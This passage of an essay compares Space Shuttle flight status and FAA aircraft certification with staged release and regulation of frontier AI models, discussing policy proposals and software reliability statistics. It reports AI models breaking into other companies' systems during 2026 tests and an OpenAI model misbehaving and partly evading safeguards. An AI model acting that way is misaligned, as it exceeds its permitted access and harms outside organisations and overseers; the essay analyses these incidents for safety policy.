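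OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. On this account, laboratory tests cannot replace a limited release, because test conditions never fully match real use.

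This is a good argument, and the Shuttle's history supports it. NASA could not have learned on the ground how the boosters' pressure wave would strike the orbiter or how cold would bend the orbiter. Robinson's nuclear comparison also shares a weakness with the Columbia board's comparison with the Navy's reactors, because AI companies lack the nuclear industry's long experience.

The method works only if each step is small, closely watched and easy to reverse. OpenAI's internal trial met those conditions, but giving a new model to hundreds of millions of people within days does not obviously meet them. Limited access also cannot prevent failures that occur before release. OpenAI published its article on 20 July and the next day disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened during testing.

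Barkett and colleagues would keep staged release but change its default. A company would need positive evidence of safety before giving a model to more people, and someone independent of the people trying to ship it could stop the process. OpenAI met the first condition when it tested its new safeguards before restoring access, but not the second, because it judged its own results.

If release is itself the test, as developers argue in their defence, then a frontier model is still developmental when it reaches the public, whatever its label. This is not wrong in itself, and a company that keeps monitoring its model and stays ready to withdraw it is not making NASA's full mistake. But the users are then part of the test, and the advertising does not tell them so.

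### How far disclosure answers the charge

Some observers suspected the companies' motives. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly paraphrased Anthropic's message as a boast that it had outdone OpenAI: "We got 3." A frightening story about a model can be good publicity because it suggests the product is powerful. But Anthropic also admitted that it had missed a fourth incident and had mistakenly given models internet access, and both admissions reflect poorly on a company that markets itself on safety.

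Disclosing failures has practical benefits, whatever the motive. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published a failure of its own, and found break-ins that it might otherwise have missed for much longer. Before the Challenger accident, the facts about the booster joint stayed mostly within one NASA center and one contractor, so few outsiders could question them.

Openness is a weaker answer to the criticism that companies release models before they understand them. NASA did not hide the Shuttle's foam losses, but it kept flying. Publishing an anomaly makes people safer only if someone then fixes the cause or stops until they can. By that standard, Anthropic's decision to switch off internet access matters more than the report that announced it, because the company accepted tests that were less realistic and harder to run.

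## Experimental and certified status in aviation as a model for AI

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft is still experimental, and its decision determines where and for what purpose the aircraft may fly and who may be aboard. NASA, by contrast, decided for itself when the Shuttle was operational, and AI companies choose their own release labels. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is among those who want a regulator like the FAA for AI.

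### Three approvals

A new airliner needs three approvals before it can carry passengers. The first is the type certificate, which covers the design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on how to show that the design meets each safety rule, and the manufacturer then does the calculations, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA's *How it Works* divides the process into seven phases, beginning with briefings and paperwork. According to the copy of the rules in ChanRobles' *Type Certificates*, an application for an airliner is valid for five years unless the manufacturer shows when applying that it needs longer.

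The second approval, the production certificate, covers the factory. The FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that the agency audits the manufacturer's quality system and then lets the manufacturer build duplicates of the approved design. The third, the airworthiness certificate, covers a single aircraft. Under *Airworthiness Certificates* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an aircraft from an approved factory gets this certificate without further proof, though the FAA may inspect it first. The certificate stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require.

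Reagan's 1982 announcement didn't separate the questions of design, construction and maintenance. He declared a whole fleet operational based on one orbiter's flights, although a well-designed vehicle can still be badly built or maintained.

### What an experimental aircraft may do

An aircraft without a type certificate can fly under an experimental certificate, but only for a listed purpose. The main purposes are research, showing that a design meets the rules, crew training, exhibitions, air racing, market surveys (including sales demonstrations) and flying home-built aircraft. An applicant planning an experiment must tell the FAA the experiment's purpose, how many flights or how much time it will take, and where it will take place. Certificates for research, compliance tests, crew training and market surveys last no more than three years, after which the owner has to apply for renewal.

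CustomsMobile's *Aircraft having experimental certificates* lists the operating limits. Nobody may use an experimental aircraft for airline or charter service, or for several other kinds of paid transport, though the FAA has explained in a legal opinion that not all paid use is forbidden. The aircraft must stay in an assigned area until its operator has shown that it is controllable at all normal speeds and has no hazardous characteristics. It may not fly over densely populated areas or in busy airways without special permission. The operator must tell everyone aboard and air traffic control that the aircraft is experimental.

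Under these limits, people aboard get a warning and can decline to fly. People on the ground don't have that choice, so eCFR's *Flight test areas* allows flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic.

Before certification, a manufacturer may use an experimental aircraft for sales demonstrations once the aircraft has flown 50 hours, or fewer if the FAA agrees. An aircraft nearing full approval can also receive a provisional certificate. eCFR's *Provisionally certificated civil aircraft* allows crew training, demonstrations to buyers and service testing, but normally no airline flights. The aircraft may carry only people who have a proper interest in these activities or whom both the manufacturer and the FAA have specifically authorized. If either finds that safety requires a change, nobody may fly the aircraft until the manufacturer has made the change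 and the FAA has approved it. An aircraft at that stage could not have entered commercial cargo service, as Columbia did on its fifth flight.

### One catastrophe in a billion hours

To certify an airliner, the FAA requires that the worse the result of a failure, the less likely the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to show that a design meets this requirement.

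| Severity of the failure | Typical result | Highest allowed chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, perhaps injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from dividing an overall risk target among possible failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could kill people, so each can have only a hundredth of that risk, or 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is.

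Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour by flying, since that would take about three billion hours without the failure. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts and the backups between them. The result depends on their assumptions, and it can be worthless if a common cause disables both a part and its backup, as with the Shuttle's two O-rings.

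The Airbus A350-900 is an example of how flight testing precedes certification and passenger service. It first flew on 14 June 2013, and over the next 15 months five test aircraft flew more than 2,600 hours. One of them spent about three weeks in the summer of 2014 flying between airports around the world, much as it would in airline service. European regulators certified the design on 30 September 2014, and the FAA followed on 12 November. Qatar Airways carried the first paying passengers in January 2015.

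Columbia had flown about 470 hours when Reagan spoke. Even 2,600 hours without a loss shows only that the chance of a loss was below about 1 in 870 per hour, and the target for the whole aircraft is more than 11,000 times stricter. The test flights were mainly meant to check whether the aircraft behaved as its engineers had calculated. If it did, the regulators had some reason to trust the calculations about failures too rare to see in testing. By this standard, Columbia's first flight should have reduced confidence in NASA's models, because several of their predictions were wrong.

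### Passengers who sign for the risk

Private spaceflight has a third status, neither experimental nor certified. In 2004 Congress allowed companies to carry paying passengers on spacecraft that no regulator had certified as safe for them. The FAA still licenses each operator, but mainly to protect people not taking part in the flight, such as those on the ground. Expected casualties among them must be no more than one per 10,000 launches.

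Congress also barred the FAA from writing most rules for the passengers' safety, except for rules on designs or practices that had killed or seriously injured someone, or nearly done so. Supporters argued that regulators knew too little to write good rules, and that bad ones might lock companies into poor designs. The ban was supposed to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently in 2024, when it moved the end date to 1 January 2028.

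Passengers get information about the risks instead of a certified vehicle. The operator must tell them in writing what the known hazards are, that there may be unknown ones, and that they could die. It must describe its vehicle's safety record and say how many people have flown in space and how many of them died or were seriously injured. It must also state that the United States government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers can ask questions before they sign. Christa McAuliffe's briefings seem to have contained only some of this.

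Companies can test a reusable suborbital vehicle under an experimental permit before they carry customers. CustomsMobile's *Eligibility for an experimental permit* lists three purposes: research, showing that the vehicle meets the requirements for a licence, and crew training. In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight with no customers aboard, killing one of its two pilots. Investigators found that the pilot who died had unlocked the movable tail too early, and that the builder had not protected the vehicle against a single human error like this. Virgin Galactic did not fly paying customers until 2023.

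Consent suits a small number of adults who choose a dangerous adventure. It does not cover people outside the vehicle, so the FAA still limits the risk to them. The "learning period" also shows how long a temporary exemption can last. It was originally set at eight years and will have lasted more than 23 by 2028, though its defenders can say that there have been few flights to learn from.

### NASA certifies other people's spacecraft

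NASA was much stricter when it hired companies to take its astronauts to the space station. It wrote the requirements, including the 1 in 270 limit on the chance of losing a crew, and reviewed each company's design and tests. SpaceX flew its Crew Dragon capsule without a crew in March 2019 and tested the escape system during a launch in January 2020. Two astronauts test-flew the capsule that May. NASA estimated the chance of losing them at 1 in 276. It certified the system that November, days before the first regular mission.

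The difference between 276 and 270 means little because the uncertainty in such estimates is far larger. But NASA had stated in advance what it would accept and had independent reasons to believe the company had met that standard, neither of which was true of the Shuttle in 1982. Certification did not mean that the capsule was as safe as an airliner, and the astronauts were still accepting a risk that no airline passenger would.

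The 2024 flight of Boeing's Starliner tested how seriously NASA took the difference between experimental and certified status. The capsule carried two test pilots to the International Space Station in June, and on the way several thrusters failed and helium leaked. Engineers disagreed about how likely the thrusters were to fail again during the return, so NASA kept the astronauts on the station and brought the capsule home empty in September. It landed safely, and the pilots returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

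Starliner's safe landing does not show that NASA was wrong to return it without its crew, just as the Shuttle's safe landings did not show that its foam was harmless. Because NASA had not certified Starliner, those who wanted to put the crew aboard had to show that it was safe, whereas Columbia's engineers had to show that the Shuttle was unsafe. Starliner's uncertified status only partly explains the decision, since NASA also had another spacecraft available and many of its managers remembered Columbia.

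### A certified aircraft that crashed

Boeing's 737 MAX had every approval it needed when it entered service in 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Barkett and colleagues trace the problem to Boeing's decision to modify the 737 rather than design a new aircraft. Modifying it was faster and cheaper, and Boeing could have it certified as a variant so that airlines would not need costly simulator training for their pilots. But larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. At first, MCAS could move the tail only slightly and only in unusual conditions. Boeing later gave it much more power while letting it rely on one sensor.

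Boeing's arithmetic was sound, but the rule linking severity to probability did not catch this because the company had wrongly rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" instead of catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Under that assumption, a single sensor was acceptable and the one-in-a-billion standard did not apply.

According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also cited past experience, telling regulators that the system had worked well in a military tanker, although the version in the MAX had important differences that pilots did not know about. NASA made a similar mistake when it counted launches in warm weather as evidence that a launch in the cold would be safe.

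The FAA should have caught these errors, but it had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees. Barkett and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that found FAA managers had overruled their engineers. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. NASA had responded in much the same way to the foam loss on STS-112.

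A certificate is weak protection if the manufacturer does the certifying and gains by describing a change as small. The system still has value, because regulators can ground an aircraft and set conditions for its return. Within days of the second crash, regulators around the world had grounded every MAX, some of them acting before the FAA. The FAA let the aircraft return in November 2020, after requiring Boeing to make MCAS compare two sensors and pilots to train in a simulator. Regulators used these powers too late to prevent the second crash, but no AI regulator in the United States has equivalent powers.

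### An experimental class for AI

Applying the aviation model to frontier models means finding an equivalent for each part of it. Some of these are fairly obvious.

| Question | In aviation | Possible rule for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it before approval? | Test crews and others with a reason to be aboard | Staff, outside evaluators and selected customers who know its status |
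| Where may it operate? | Away from populated areas and busy airways | Isolated systems, with no unmonitored access to outsiders' computers |
| How long does the status last? | Up to three years for research, then renewal | A fixed period, with a new application to extend it |
| What ends it? | Proof that the design meets written rules | Safety evidence for stated uses, in proportion to the possible harm |
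| What needs new approval? | Major changes to the design | Retraining, new tools or access, weaker safeguards, riskier uses |
| Who decides? | The FAA, partly through manufacturers' staff | A government agency, or private evaluators under its licence |

The second row would have mattered most in 2026, when AI models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. The developers were in effect flying an experimental aircraft over a city by mistake. A rule on where tests may take place might have prevented the break-ins, especially if someone other than the developer had checked that the test environment was cut off from the internet.

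The evidence needed to end experimental status is the hardest part of the aviation model to apply to AI. Aircraft engineers start with a list of dangerous failures and a good understanding of what causes them. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything. A limit on the risk per use would also be too weak for a very popular product. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gave it one task a week, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per task would still cause more than one catastrophe a week on average. A regulator would have to limit the total expected harm, as the FAA does for people on the ground during a private space launch.

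Certifying a model for particular uses may be more practical. The same model might be approved for drafting letters, provisional for writing software that a person reviews, and experimental for running a bank's computers unsupervised. The main objection is that a model released for one purpose is easy to use for another. An aircraft's owner could break the rules too, but an aircraft in the wrong place is easier for a regulator to spot than a chatbot giving medical advice.

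The 737 MAX is also relevant to what counts as a new AI model. AI companies often release a model as a numbered update to an earlier one, and the developer knows best how much has changed. If updates escape most of the scrutiny that new models get, companies will have the same reason as Boeing to call a large change an update. A regulator could reduce this problem by running the same tests on every version and treating any version that behaves very differently as a new design, whatever the developer calls it.

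### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried something close to a staged status for one narrow use of AI. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot program began in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

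The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. This restriction limits the harm from mistakes in the pilot program, as flying over open water does in a flight test, because these treatments are unlikely to do serious harm and the patient can usually stop using them. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, after a doctor had made the original choice.

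Reviewing 100 or even 500 prescriptions would be far too few for a dangerous drug. If doctors found no harmful prescription among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and a clean record for all 500 would lower that limit only to 0.6 percent. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but it would not be for a drug that can cause birth defects or liver damage. For other uses, a regulator should match the length of each stage to the possible harm and not copy the figures 100 and 500 for anything more dangerous.

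The number of patients is also a poor reason by itself to relax the checks, as the number of test flights was for the Shuttle. A stronger version of Utah's scheme would set a maximum error rate for each stage and move the AI back a stage if it exceeded that rate. It would also restart the count after any major update, since results from the first 300 patients are weak evidence of how a replacement model will perform.

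### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly exempts research, testing and development done before a product is placed on the market, but the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Supplying a product for free can still count as placing it on the market, so a company cannot escape the law by calling a public release a "research preview".

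Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They do not need permission to release them. The rules are stricter for systems with certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or education. Developers must show that these systems comply before selling them, though in many cases they do the assessment themselves. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

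The Act also has something much like an experimental certificate for these sensitive systems. A company can test one in real conditions before it goes on sale, but only under a plan that the authorities have approved. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions are closer to the FAA's rules than any that apply to launching a chatbot.

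The main weakness of the European line is that it marks a commercial event, and putting a model on sale does not make it better understood. A model may also do harm before it is sold, as the break-ins during tests showed.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, so the law covers some use before release. These disclosures are comparable to the notice given to passengers in an experimental aircraft. The law has no equivalent of aircraft certification, because it gives no official the power to approve or refuse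 a model.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei had supported the transparency law SB 53, but by June 2026 he thought transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed modelling AI regulation on the FAA. Outside testers would examine every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that might speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers might work for a public agency or for private organizations that the government licensed and inspected.

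Private testers raise the same problem as the 737 MAX, since a company may prefer an evaluator who is easy to satisfy. Anthropic's accompanying framework partly addresses this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that evaluators could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Assignment is probably the more important part, because an evaluator who depends on being chosen again is not really independent.

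The necessary expertise is also scarce. Barkett and colleagues argue that knowledge of frontier models accumulates inside the companies that build them, so outsiders fall further behind every year. They also propose a separate body to investigate accidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the FAA and the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a rival plan from OpenAI for working out how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or create the assessors.

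*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation on 30 November and rejected a general pause. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises them. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test it. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A new and much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors, and the government would moderate the industry's pace.

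The first and third principles would improve on the European line because they apply while a model is still inside the company. The wait works like an experimental certificate that forbids one purpose. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could make it much longer. If the agency could not extend it, the wait would have the same fault as the Shuttle's four test flights, since completing a fixed number of days or flights does not show that anyone has learned enough. The wait is useful only if evaluators study the model during that time and can extend the wait when they find something they cannot explain.

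Amodei has begun a voluntary version. Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving later ones, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the idea but thinks the periods are too short. By Lifland's very uncertain estimate, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Lifland would pause AI development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because learning to build superhuman AI safely may take many years.

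David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the argument that mandatory tests and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that small companies adapting many models for business customers could not.

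Aviation gives this argument some support. Certifying an airliner is very expensive, and two companies build most of the world's large ones, although the cost of designing and manufacturing them would keep out most competitors anyway. But the FAA does not hold every builder to the airliner standard. Someone who builds an aircraft at home for education or recreation can fly it under an experimental certificate with no fixed end date. AI rules could likewise apply fully only to the largest developers. Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. VandeHei and Allen point out, however, that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards.

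Anthropic could afford to comply with its own proposals, so Sacks has reason to look closely at who benefits. But a motive is not evidence that a rule is bad, and some of Amodei's terms would cost Anthropic a good deal. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability for harm, and that states should be free in most areas to set stricter rules than Congress. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would more likely ask for a single national rule and immunity for those who follow it.

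None of this is law yet. In September 2026 the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By 20 November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had reported proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national minimum. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill has to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Until one becomes law, American developers will keep deciding for themselves when a model is ready for the public.

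## Where the comparison between Shuttle flights and AI releases fails

Both AI rules modelled on aviation and warnings drawn from the Shuttle assume that releasing a model is something like flying a new vehicle. The most obvious difference is how often each is used. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times in 30 years. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked only one question a week, ChatGPT would answer 135 questions in less than a tenth of a second. This difference makes the AI case milder in some respects, but other differences make it worse.

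### What counts as a flight

Engineers have to choose a unit before they can say how reliable a system is. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives several examples. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, the useful figure is the chance that it fails when needed. For an aircraft's flight controls, the chance of failure per flight may be more useful than the chance per hour, because most of the danger comes at take-off and landing.

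An AI "flight" could be any of three things, and the size of the record depends on which one people count.

| What counts as one flight | Size of the record | What a clean record supports |
|---|---|---|
| A single use | Billions for a popular model | Confidence about common requests |
| A deployment: one model at work in one setting, such as a hospital | Many, but very different from one another | Confidence about that setting |
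| A model generation | A handful for each developer | Weak confidence about the next generation |

Counting individual uses is a sensible way to find out how often a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose, but a poor way to judge whether the next generation will be dangerously good at breaking into computers, because earlier models may not have had that ability at all. On that question, a developer's record is shorter than the 24 flights NASA had before Challenger's last launch.

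### What billions of uses can show

For common faults, the problem is much milder with AI because a release is used far more often than the Shuttle flew. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would appear within minutes of a popular release. If a fault has not occurred in three billion uses, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in a billion for its rate.

Software engineers once thought it was impractical to collect evidence on this scale. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a program that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a program would have to run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers would need about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. If 100 million people used an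 AI model at once, they would accumulate ten billion hours of use in about four days.

That calculation assumes the uses are independent trials, but they aren't. Software doesn't wear out as a booster seal does. Its faults are there from the start, and whether they cause a failure depends on which inputs people happen to give it. Running an ordinary program a million times on the same input reveals no more than running it once. An AI model's answers vary, so repeating an input reveals more, but every copy of the model has the same underlying weaknesses.

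Suppose that a million uses fall into 1,000 kinds of situation, and that the model handles each kind either always safely or never safely. A million uses without a failure then count as only 1,000 trials. The upper limit on the share of dangerous situations is 0.3 percent, a thousand times higher than the 3 in a million we would get by counting every use as a separate trial. Real use lies between these extremes. If a fault appears only in a situation nobody has tried, the record can't reveal it, just as launches in warm weather couldn't show whether a launch in cold weather was safe.

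Rare faults also tend to remain longest, because testers usually find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each later repair therefore improves the program less. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testing the program for almost 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large programs in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

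A fault so rare that it hardly matters on one machine could cause an error about every two days with a million copies running. Mass use therefore exposes rare faults, but users experience the errors that reveal them.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer who has no other information and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours. To expect a million failure-free hours after a test of only 1,000, the observer must already have been nearly convinced of the system's reliability before the test began.

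The AI case is worse still because some people search for the prompts most likely to defeat a model's safeguards, whereas nobody was searching for the weather most likely to destroy a Shuttle. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers disturbed an AI agent's surroundings in ways chosen to make it fail, and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced. Once an attacker finds such a weakness, others can exploit it at will, however rarely it would arise by chance.

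A failure also has to be noticed before it counts as evidence. A broken booster is obvious, but a user may believe an AI's wrong answer and never report it. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisited its authors' basic argument after about 20 years and found it still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers now had to ask whether they could trust the test equipment and its way of telling right answers from wrong ones. The break-ins of 2026 came partly from similar misplaced trust in a test environment.

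### New models and old records

Atlantis in 2011 was still much the same kind of vehicle as Columbia in 1981, though NASA had redesigned the booster joints and improved the engines and tank. AI developers, by contrast, train new models partly to do things the old ones could not, and the old models' record is least informative about those new abilities.

When people judge a new product by earlier ones, the sample may be too small, or the new product may differ in some way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no good measure of how similar two programs are. Even if every product were equally likely to succeed, a short record would not prove much. For someone who starts with no idea how good a developer is, the chance that its next product will succeed after *n* successes in *n* attempts is

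(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

If all 12 of the OpenAI launches that David Robinson worked on had been acceptably safe, the formula would give a 13/14, or 93 percent, chance that the next one would be too. Littlewood and Strigini think such estimates are probably too optimistic for software, because the next product is likely to be different. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies treat earlier releases as precedent instead of proof, and require new safety evidence for each more capable generation.

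Frequent change has advantages too. NASA needed 32 months to fly again after the Challenger accident, whereas an AI company can sometimes retrain a model or add a safeguard in days. Replacing models quickly might also give engineers less time to get used to a particular fault, as NASA did with damaged O-rings. But the same company makes the next model and can carry over its idea of which faults are acceptable.

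A repair is also a change that needs testing. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large programs eventually reached a point where another repair was as likely to make them worse as better. Engineers have to run a repaired program for a long time to be confident that the repair has not added a new danger. I expect change to make a past record less useful for AI than it was for the Shuttle, even though AI developers can fix known faults faster.

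### Harm, withdrawal and bystanders

Nobody could overlook or undo the loss of an orbiter. Most AI failures do much less damage, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can usually withdraw it. When a long-running model misbehaved in 2026, OpenAI cut off its staff's access to it, whereas NASA could not call off a launch once the boosters were lit.

A developer cannot effectively withdraw a model once its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are public. Anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list the release or theft of a model's weights among the shocks society should prepare for. They also note that open models help outside researchers study the risks, so keeping weights secret makes that research harder. Even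 if the weights are private, withdrawing the model cannot recover stolen data or reverse a medical decision that someone has already acted on.

AI failures can also be harder to recognise than a burned O-ring. Barkett and colleagues concede that with AI it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or just how the system works. They think this strengthens their concern, because people cannot correct what they cannot see. The uncertainty also makes the theory harder to apply, since researchers have to identify a deviation before they can say that a company has come to accept it.

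Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation systems have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Some AI products will be more like cars, and others more like social media. A model that gave millions of people slightly worse advice might do a lot of harm without causing an identifiable accident.

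The Shuttle mainly endangered the people aboard, who had agreed to fly. When Columbia broke up over Texas, the debris injured nobody on the ground. AI can harm people who have never used it, such as the customers of a company whose systems a model enters. *AI Accidents*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that AI could cause more accidents than the Shuttle or nuclear power because it will be used throughout society. That makes the AI case worse, even if the average accident is much smaller.

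### Rival companies

NASA ran one government programme with one kind of vehicle, whereas several companies sell competing frontier models. Competition gives customers an alternative and may hurt careless companies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as the most cautious, became the leader in safety. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

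Four companies are a small sample, and regulators helped produce this result because they could revoke a licence. No American regulator has that power over frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition has often made industries less safe, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, because customers could not judge safety and companies did not pay for the harm they caused. They propose regulating each industry so that companies bear those costs.

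Switching to another model also helps only if the other model does not fail in the same way. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program, each run on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version gets an input wrong, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to get it wrong too.

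Safety can depend heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose three programs vote on an answer once a second, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of a wrong result in an hour is about 1 in 90 million. If they are not, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. Competing AI models are unlikely to be fully independent, since their developers use similar methods and much of the same public text. Competition therefore makes the AI case milder than the Shuttle's when one company fails, but much less so when the whole industry shares a weakness.

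Barkett and colleagues also concede that they sometimes treat companies and governments as if they worked the same way. NASA had to satisfy Congress and the White House, while an AI company has to satisfy customers and investors. Both may feel pressure to release early, but a remedy that works for one might not work for the other. For example, independent funding for a safety office is easier to arrange in a government agency than in a company that controls its own budget.

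### The argument that AI is normal technology

"Operational" is a fair label for many uses of AI. If a model writes a dull summary of an email or suggests a poor title, the user can see the problem and ignore the result. Nobody needs to investigate each failure as a test engineer would. The Shuttle had no such low-risk use, because even a flight with a trivial cargo carried a crew.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend a broader version of this view. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but consider it a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies. They think its effects will spread over decades, because businesses must develop useful products and then reorganize their work around them. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power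 station.

They also expect organizations to trust AI in stages, letting a system make important decisions only after it has worked well on minor tasks. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, and its owners shut it down and redesign it long before they would put it in charge of anything important. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop partly because their makers had to expand each trial slowly to keep it safe.

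Companies can add further protection outside the model by limiting which systems it can access, monitoring its actions and installing automatic cut-offs. The British nuclear industry took a similar approach to software, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Under its guidelines, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so other safety equipment had to provide the rest of the protection.

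On this view, most of the Shuttle comparison is too pessimistic, because people would not depend completely on a technology they had barely tested. Utah's prescribing pilot fits the argument well. The 2026 break-ins fit it less well, because the models gained access to other organizations' systems during testing, before anyone had made the careful decision to trust them with it that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the break-ins did limited damage and led developers to change their procedures, which is roughly how people are supposed to learn from minor failures.

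A technology can also be normal and still be dangerous. Kroll and colleagues agree that AI is not too new for earlier safety lessons to apply, and they reject the idea that risk "from AI" is separate from the people and organizations around it. Yet they take the Challenger accident as a reason for more concern about ordinary AI systems, because they think organizations can cause disasters by mishandling any technology, unusual or not.

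The strongest disagreement is over whether there will be time to learn. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the view that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, quickly become far more capable than any human, and transform the world soon afterwards. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view, partly because well-informed researchers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. If it is right, organizations may not have decades to adapt, and tests on minor tasks may provide little evidence about a much more capable successor.

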